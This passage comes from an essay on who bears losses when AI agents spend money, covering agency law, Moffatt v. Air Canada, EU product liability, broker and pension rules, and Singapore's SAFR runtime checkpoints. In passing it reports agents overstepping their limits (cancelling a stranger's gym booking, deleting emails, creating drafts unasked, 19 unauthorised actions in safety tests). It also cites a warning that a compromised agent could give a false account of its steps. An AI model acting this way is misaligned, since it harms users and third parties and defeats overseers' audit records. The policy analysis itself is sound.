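Wagman writes that no rule decides who bears the loss when an agent spends within its limit but against the user's wishes. The Mondaq briefing considers the law between the user and her bank "sufficiently clear", and the three holiday payments mostly support this. Both see a gap in the law between the user and the company that provides the agent. When Robinhood launched an agent card that it could offer to about 700,000 Gold customers, Fortune (2026) also listed responsibility for failed and fraudulent purchases among the unsolved problems.

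The family's complaints against the provider differ in strength. If they typed the dates, booking the wrong weekend contradicted an express instruction, and they have a good claim that the agent exceeded its authority. They never mentioned a distance from the beach, so they would have to argue that "a beach holiday" implied one. The complaint about the bags falls between these two, because most families flying for a week need luggage, but some would give it up for a lower fare.

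The briefing gives a similar example, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an unspoken condition. A court would have to decide based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive.

The provider usually holds most of those records. Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which could resolve a simple disagreement quickly. The briefing advises providers to record what the user reviewed and authorised, because a voice prompt or a ticked box proves too little. But this advice is meant to help companies defend themselves, and a log built for that purpose may show that the mother pressed "confirm" without preserving the screen that displayed the wrong dates.

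The provider's terms can sharply limit what a user recovers, even on a strong claim. If the provider used a cap like Public's and charged $20 a month, a family that lost $2,600 on flights could recover at most $240. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing card protections, according to Wagman. Neither helps much with this holiday, because the merchants did what they promised.

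### When software exceeds its authority

The law of agency has dealt with this problem in human agents for centuries. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. If a human travel agent books the wrong weekend, the family may still be bound to the airline because the travel agent appeared to have authority. They might also be bound if they ratify the booking, for instance by learning of the mistake and travelling anyway. But the travel agent has a legal duty to the family to stay within their instructions and take reasonable care. They can sue him for the cost, so he ends up bearing the loss from his mistake.

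The last step of this sequence doesn't work with an AI agent, because the agent is not a legal person and can't owe a duty, own money or be a defendant. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in unexpected ways. The airline can therefore hold the family to the booking much as if they had made it themselves, but the family can't sue the agent.

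The family could argue that the company behind the software is their agent. The argument has some appeal when a provider sells a service that promises to plan and book a holiday on its own. Brokers have written their terms to avoid that conclusion. Public describes its service as a tool for "self-directed" transactions, and Robinhood stresses that it doesn't supervise outside agents. A court could look past this wording to what the company actually does, but the family would have to persuade it to.

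Supporters of open access for agents also describe an agent as an extension of its user. Pattison and colleagues argue that an authorised delegate needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises the user's. That supports a user's claim to send an agent to any site she may visit herself, but after a bad purchase, a merchant can use the same reasoning to argue that she agreed to whatever her agent agreed to. Platforms don't always accept the claim about access. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, Pattison and colleagues see a standard emerging under which an agent needs permission from the platform as well as the user.

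Agency law also imposes a duty of loyalty. A human agent may not take secret commissions or put his own interests ahead of the principal's, and a court can make him hand over what he gained. If the holiday agent's provider earned a fee from the airline for steering families towards fares without bags, such a duty would give the family a claim even if the booking was within their instructions. Wagman wants enforceable standards for whose interests a consumer agent serves and how its provider discloses paid influence. She compares these with the best-interest rules for brokers and advisers.

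A duty of loyalty would not cover an honest mistake. An agent can misread a date without any conflict of interest, and a company that earns no commission can still release careless software. To recover their losses, the family would need a duty of care for the wrong weekend and proof of a conflict of interest for the bags.

### A chatbot's promise in Canada

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

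*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claim heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called this a "remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website. It said customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

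The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information and never spent Moffatt's money. Still, the reasoning is hard to reject, because a company that could blame its software would rarely have to pay for the losses the software caused. The decision would help the family in the holiday example if the airline's agent had wrongly told their agent that the cheaper fare included bags.

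*Moffatt* helps users less against the airline for the booking itself. The airline can argue that if Air Canada is responsible for the software it uses to deal with customers, a customer is likewise responsible for the software she uses to deal with airlines. *Moffatt* attributes a program's statements to the company that put it on its website, but it doesn't decide how a user and her own provider should share a loss.

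### European rules on defective software and preset choices

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim against the maker of a defective product without proving fault. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It can also treat a connected digital service, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system, as a component, so it could cover some data feeds. Makers can't exclude this liability in their terms.

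The directive would still not help the family, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, but not a purely financial loss such as the price of a useless ticket. The saver who lost $760 through a stale price would have no claim for the same reason. The directive does cover the destruction of private data, such as Summer Yue's deleted emails, but it exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw is open source, so a European in Yue's position might have nobody to claim against unless a company had built the agent into a commercial product.

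European claimants can still use national contract law, and unfair standard terms don't bind consumers in the EU. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

The European Law Institute, an association of judges, practising lawyers and academics, issued model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that help consumers choose, conclude or perform contracts. The rules generally attribute the assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, which protects merchants. In exchange, the assistant's supplier should let consumers set the parameters that guide it, and should disclose any parameters it has preset and any conflicts of interest.

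Suppose the holiday agent came with a preset to accept any cheaper fare with the same flight times. The airline's counteroffer, a fare that excludes bags, meets that condition. Under the model rules, the provider should have told the family about this preset and let them change it. A provider that had hidden the preset would be in a much worse position than one that had misjudged what families want.

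These rules bind nobody until a legislature or a court adopts them, and people often keep a default even when it is disclosed. Most of the workers Madrian and Shea studied kept a contribution rate that their employer had openly chosen for them. A disclosed preset may therefore affect as many holidays as a hidden one, while giving the provider better evidence that the family accepted it. Disclosure rules would help users more if the provider also remained responsible for unreasonable presets.

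### Three ways to allocate the loss

Wagman suggests placing each loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, a long-familiar idea in the economics of accident law. Her example is the switch from magnetic stripes to chips on payment cards, when card networks made the party that had not adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade. A settled rule would also let insurers price the risk.

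Chip cards allowed an easy test, because a shop either had a chip reader or did not. In the holiday example, the cheapest way to prevent each mistake is different. The provider could have added a date check, the family could have mentioned the beach, and either of them, or the airline, could have raised the question of bags. Wagman lists five parties that could bear a loss, including the platform that ranked the options and the payment company. A dispute among them over a $70 baggage fee would cost far more than the fee. The principle is therefore better suited to writing general rules in advance than to deciding individual cases.

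A simpler rule would make the provider pay. The provider designs the agent, sees mistakes across all its users and can fix them for everyone at once. It can also spread the cost. If one holiday in 100 goes wrong and costs $2,000 to put right, the provider needs to charge an extra $20 per booking.

The best objection is that a provider can't easily tell an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind. If another 30 families who merely regretted their trip won the same claim, the cost would rise to $80 per booking, and careful users would pay for the rest. Providers might respond by asking for approval at every step, which would remove much of the reason to use an agent. Good records of the original request would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

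The remaining option is to leave the loss with the user who delegated, which is roughly where American payment law and the brokers' terms put it now. Merchants can then rely on an order without investigating the family behind it, and the user has a reason to state her dates clearly and keep her agent's budget small. She also benefits when the agent finds a bargain.

This argument depends on her being able to control the risk. It works for the beach, which the family could have mentioned in a few words, but much less well for a preset they never saw or an instruction that the agent received but did not follow. Users could not have fixed the agent's date handling by being more careful, and they can learn almost nothing from one family's bad weekend about how often it fails. The provider can usually prevent those losses most easily, since it can change a preset for every user with a single update.

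## Supervision of those who set the limits

A provider can change a preset for every user at once, but under current contracts and payment law it seldom pays when the preset turns out to be wrong. Supervision is another way to hold providers to account, because a regulator can tell firms how to choose and test their limits, inspect their records and penalise a careless limit even if no customer sues. Few regulators have written such rules for AI agents, but two older American rules, one for stockbrokers and one for workplace pensions, already hold someone responsible for a limit or default that affects other people.

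### Limits that a broker must control itself

Brokers with access to a stock exchange sometimes let customers send orders through their connection. If a customer's software malfunctions, it can commit the broker to trades the broker cannot pay for. In November 2010 the SEC, which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", to control this risk. The rule also covers brokers that trade for themselves. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the checks it requires must be automated and must run before the trade.

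The broker must block any order that exceeds a pre-set credit or capital threshold or looks like a mistake. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adds that only authorised people may use the trading systems, and that surveillance staff must get immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025).

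The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, a large American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, old code on one of Knight's servers malfunctioned while the firm was handling 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares, and it eventually lost over $460 million. The SEC found in October 2013 that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to any automatic control. As with Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent, no software enforced the limit. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

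Regulators also check whether the limits themselves make sense. FINRA, a private body that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision, publishes the faults its inspectors find. Its *Market Access Rule* criticises firms for having unreasonable capital thresholds and daily limits, for using another company's tools without understanding them, and for letting a trading venue set their thresholds without their input.

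A similar rule for agents would require the provider to enforce spending limits in software it controls and to justify the amounts it chose. Coinbase's caps would meet the first requirement because its servers check every order. Its preset would fail because a user who sets no limit has no cap. The cashback site in the laptop example would have to find out how often a ratings company updates its scores before adopting them.

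SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary on agents in finance, gives a small example of why the limit belongs on a server. A man in Melbourne asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and couldn't restore it. A rule against this in the gym's terms wouldn't have stopped the agent.

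The comparison with brokers is imperfect. A broker that sets its threshold too high risks its own capital, as Knight did, whereas an agent provider mostly risks its users' money. The market access rule protects the broker and the market from runaway orders. It doesn't require the broker to check whether a trade suits the customer, so an equivalent rule for agents wouldn't have stopped the family's booking for the wrong weekend.

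Exclusive control also fits agents badly, because the user often knows best what her limit should be. According to The National Law Review, SEC staff let a broker hand certain regulatory controls to a client that is itself a broker, but only if the client is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. The staff therefore consider both the client's knowledge and its stake in the trading. A user who sets her own spending cap also has a stake, but she bears most of the risk. A rule for agents could let her lower the provider's ceiling freely and require a separate check before she raises it.

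### Defaults that an employer must choose prudently

American law treats the people who run a workplace pension as fiduciaries, who must act prudently and in the members' interest. These fiduciaries are generally not liable for how an employee's investments perform if she picks them herself from a suitable menu. In 2007 the Labor Department extended this protection to cases where the employee chooses nothing.

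*Fiduciary relief for investments in qualified default investment alternatives* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) treats an employee who makes no investment choice as having exercised control over her account if the plan puts her money in an approved type of default investment. The fiduciary then isn't liable for losses from the investment, but remains responsible for choosing the default prudently and monitoring it (*Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans*, Federal Register, 2007).

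The regulator also restricts what the default may be. PLANSPONSOR's *QDIA Basics* lists approved types, such as a service that adjusts the investment mix to the employee's age or a balanced fund for the whole workforce. A product that merely preserves capital qualifies only for an employee's first 120 days, so the money market fund used in 1998 by the company Madrian and Shea studied would probably not have qualified as a long-term default.

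Employees must also receive notice and be able to move their money out. Under the version of the rule in Code of Federal Regulations (2008), the notice generally comes at least 30 days before the first default investment and again before each plan year.

An employer that designs and runs the default itself gets less protection. The Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2008-03* (2008) says that such an employer remains liable for managing the investment as well as for selecting and monitoring it. Most agent providers are in that position because they write their own presets.

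Suppose the law gave agent providers the same bargain. A provider would not be liable for each loss under a preset cap if it had chosen the cap prudently, told users about it in advance and monitored how it worked. In the invented example of 100 users, a $1,000 default cost attentive users almost four times as much as a $50 one. A provider that had those figures and still chose $1,000 could hardly call the choice prudent. A provider that collected no figures could not show that it had monitored the default.

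Pension fiduciaries accept the safe harbour's conditions because they would otherwise face claims for losses. Agent providers' terms already put most losses on users and impose no comparable test, so a safe harbour would attract providers only if the law first made them liable for bad presets.

Pension defaults are also easier to judge than agent defaults. An employer can compare a fund's published returns and fees with those of similar funds. A preset such as "ask before sending" has no such benchmark, and few complaints might mean only that users didn't notice what the agent sent.

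It is also hard to decide how far a court or regulator should trust a good process. In March 2026 the Labor Department proposed a rule on how fiduciaries choose the investments on a plan's menu. According to the Federal Register's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), anyone judging a dispute should presume that a fiduciary who followed a prudent process acted prudently. This presumption makes duties predictable and avoids punishing people for bad luck. If it were applied to AI agents, it could also protect a provider that had carefully documented how it chose a harmful default, unless the process had to include data on what happened to users.

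### Singapore's checks before an agent acts

Singapore has gone further than most countries in describing controls for financial AI agents. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, counts eight industry co-authors, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa.

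SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Imagine that a company's agent asks its bank to send $50,000 to a new supplier. The request arrives in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. As Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes, four components then handle it:

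- The agent identity component checks the agent against a registry before anything else happens.
- The controls repository supplies the rules that apply. Here, the company's mandate allows payments up to $60,000, and a bank policy calls for extra care with new payees.
- The disposition engine chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate to a person, execute automatically, or let the action proceed under observation. Because the payee is new, it escalates.
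- The audit log records the decision in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

According to Boksic, the engine weighs how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators and how unusual it looks. A $50,000 payment might go through automatically if the company paid that supplier every month.

Under SAFR, the financial institution is meant to own the rulebook. The law firm Rajah & Tann calls the controls repository "the institution's configurable rulebook". The institution fills it from its own policies, legal requirements, product rules and user mandates. Users can therefore contribute a limit, but the institution decides how to store it and how it fits with the other rules. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* likewise describes the mandates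 and risk limits as the institution's.

An institution that sets the rules for an AI model may not control how they are applied. If a bank's rule requires only that payments be "reasonable", the model's behaviour determines what counts as reasonable. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board (an international group of financial authorities), warns that an institution's authority can shift "implicitly and unobserved" into a model's behaviour in this way.

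The log would help reconstruct a bad trade. Boksic quotes SAFR as requiring the log to record the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time taken at each stage. The envelope should also list the data the agent retrieved. In the case of the saver who bought a collapsing token, that list would reveal the stale price only if the feed supplied a timestamp and the system kept it.

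Boksic notes SAFR's warning that a hidden attack could make an agent submit a false but consistent account of its steps. He recommends comparing that account with an independent record of the agent's requests. His company sells software that makes such records, but his reasoning is sound. Fintech News Singapore reports two ways to install the checkpoint: the agent can produce the record itself, or a gateway can intercept its requests to other systems. The gateway gives the institution evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

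SAFR isn't binding, so firms that ignore it break no rule today. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't predict future guidance. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* nonetheless expects inspectors to ask firms about it. That forecast extrapolates from several earlier MAS frameworks, including the 2018 principles on fairness and accountability in AI, which began as voluntary documents written with industry and now shape what supervisors discuss with firms.

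### What Singapore expects of firms that use agents

MAS set out its expectations on 7 October 2026 in its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk frameworks, and until October 2028 to meet the rest. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance is needed on agents.

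Breaking guidelines of this kind is not an offence in Singapore, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risks.

The AI risk management guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) put responsibility on the institution that offers the service, even if another company built the AI. A bank that rents an agent can't answer a complaint from MAS by blaming the supplier. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* reports that the bank must get enough assurance from its suppliers and add its own controls where it can't. If the risk remains too high, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. MAS therefore influences the software company and the data supplier indirectly, through the bank's purchasing decisions. This works well for a large bank that can switch suppliers, but less well for a small firm that depends on one of a few model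 developers.

The evidence includes an inventory of AI systems. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, the inventory should list each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it. Low-risk uses such as proofreading emails need only basic policies.

Singapore also has a voluntary framework for agents in every industry. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published it in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) collects best practices for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

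IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how much it can decide for itself about how to reach a goal). A firm can restrict either. It can give an agent read-only access, so that the agent plans freely but cannot delete files, or it can let the agent delete files but require approval each time. IMDA recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, and regularly auditing whether the people who give that approval are still paying attention.

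One of its suggestions is to monitor how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. These figures would have helped in Yan's experiment, where participants felt in control whether or not they were blocking overreach. To tell whether users approve requests carefully or out of habit, a firm could occasionally insert one they should refuse.

IMDA also wants organisations to tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what the users' own responsibilities are. Telling users their responsibilities is fair if they can act on the information. But it could become another way to pass on the risk if a firm only tells them to watch an agent whose rules they can't see.

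### Britain, the European Union and the United States

The UK has so far relied mainly on rules that predate agents. Since 2023, its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has applied a Consumer Duty that requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers and to design products that meet their needs. The Duty binds both the firm that designs a financial product and the firm that sells it, so it could apply to the company that chose a preset, if that company is within the FCA's remit. The firm must monitor how customers fare, so it should have evidence of how many users lose money under a default.

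The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law in other markets. It can decide for itself that a company has misled consumers, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It might look into a setting labelled "Needs approval" that sometimes lets an agent act without approval. Claw Times reports that a forum of four British regulators, including the FCA and the CMA, published a paper on agents in April 2026 that identified seven areas of compliance risk, one of which was fragmented accountability. The paper discusses possible future problems and adds no new duties.

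The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The provider of such a system must design it so that people can understand, override and stop it, and must build in automatic logs. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee it and generally keep the logs for at least six months. A company that supplies a component must agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

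The listed financial uses are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. The Act would cover an agent that decides on a loan, but probably not one that buys laptops or trades tokens. The Act's scope therefore matters more to the laptop buyer than the postponement does.

The US Treasury published a risk management framework for AI in finance on 19 February 2026. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts 230 control objectives in it. The framework is voluntary, so brokers' binding duties still come mostly from older rules, such as the market access rule, which makes no exception for orders from an AI agent.

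| Arrangement | Who answers for the limit | Reach over data suppliers | Binding? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | The broker | Through the broker's checks on vendors | Yes | Automated controls, records, yearly certificate |
| Default pension rule | Whoever selects the default | None directly | A condition of protection from liability | Prudent selection, monitoring, notices |
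| SAFR | The financial institution | Through the institution's controls | No | Envelope and audit log |
| MAS guidelines | The financial institution | Through assurance from suppliers | Supervisory expectation | Inventory, risk assessments, tests |
| IMDA framework | The deployer, with defined roles for vendors | Through contracts | No | Tests, monitoring, audits of human oversight |
| UK Consumer Duty | The designer and seller of a financial product | Through the firm's product checks | Yes | Data on how customers fare |
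| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The provider and the deployer | Written agreements with component suppliers | Yes, from the postponed dates | Technical documents, logs, named overseers |

### Tools for checking a limit

Of the tools that supervisors use, naming an owner takes the least effort. If a bank's inventory names the person who approved a $1,000 cap, that person can expect to have to explain it, and Nissenbaum's problem of many hands becomes easier to manage. Naming someone helps only if that person has the power to change the cap. A manager at the cashback site, for example, may be listed as the owner of an agent whose presets the software company controls.

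Change logs can reveal errors that a named owner misses. FINRA expects brokers to document why they adjust a threshold and to make sure that temporary adjustments revert. Under a similar rule, an agent provider that raised every user's cap for a busy shopping weekend would have to record the reason and lower the cap again on Monday. Comparing the intended change with the actual one might have exposed OpenAI's accidental cut to the "Extended" reasoning setting sooner, though a log wouldn't have prevented it. In its May revision, IMDA added advice on managing changes because small changes can have outsized effects in complex systems.

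Neither tool shows whether the limit works, but independent testing does. It found some of the clearest faults described so far, such as the drafts Claude created without asking and the folder access that old Cowork sessions kept. Yet supervisors mostly accept tests that firms run on themselves. Under the AI Act, providers can assess most of the listed high-risk systems themselves. Outside researchers with test accounts may also lack access to the logs and data feeds, so inspectors with legal powers can find problems that they would miss. The British AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents in 122 formal test runs, according to SC Media. These were stress tests, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use, but the results show that testers can find overreach before customers do.

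Publishing the defaults takes providers little effort and lets people compare them. The two companies' documentation shows, for example, that Circle presets a cap and Coinbase doesn't. Publication does little to protect individual users, who will probably keep the default anyway. It is more useful to journalists, researchers and competitors, especially if the provider also publishes how many users keep the default and how much they lose under it.

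Users and shops also need a way to contest a limit. A wrongly excluded shop can lose sales for months because of an out-of-date score, and it has no contract with the agent's users. Firms owe most of the duties above to their regulators, so the people affected can't invoke them directly. British customers can, however, complain about a financial firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation, and the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. A right to a correction would help the shop more, provided someone other than the ratings company decided disputes.

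These tools work best together. In the case of the saver's stale price, an owner could explain why the template had no limit on the age of prices, a log could record whether anyone had removed one, and a test with a frozen feed would have revealed the fault before she deposited her money. A regulator who had to pick one would have helped her most by choosing the test, because the others mainly help after the loss.

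### Who should write the standards

Companies have a good case for writing much of the detail themselves. They know how orders, cards and data feeds work, and they can revise a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. IMDA took four months to publish a revision that drew on dozens of companies' experience, while the EU was postponing duties it had already enacted. Common standards also help users, because a mandate that only one bank can read protects a customer only at that bank. Boksic reports that SAFR identifies fragmentation as a problem, because institutions have each built their own guardrails, which don't work together.

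Private rules can also assign losses in a useful way. The card networks' rule on chip cards did so, and no legislature had to choose the technology.

But the networks were dividing losses among businesses that could all bargain with them. Agent users are not represented in most of these discussions. Boksic names only banks and card networks as SAFR's co-authors, and Fintech News Singapore lists use cases from firms such as Circle, Ant International and Manulife. A bank that helps write a standard has reason to favour rules that treat a signed mandate as the customer's consent, because a customer who consented finds it harder to get a refund. It has less reason to propose that banks pay when a mandate misstates what the customer wanted.

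This doesn't imply bad faith. A bank's engineers may write about the problems they know, such as identifying an agent or keeping a log, and leave compensation to someone else. Charltons Quantum advises firms to join the group that will draft SAFR's next version, since "frameworks are shaped by those in the room". The advice makes commercial sense, and the quoted reason is also a fair summary of the objection.

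FINRA is an example of a middle course. The brokerage industry funds this private body, but the SEC must approve most of its rules after public comment. A standards group for agents could work similarly. Engineers would define how a mandate expresses a spending limit, and a public authority would decide who bears the loss when the limit is wrong. These decisions sometimes overlap. For example, if engineers leave delivery charges out of a spending cap, they also decide who pays those charges when the total exceeds the cap.
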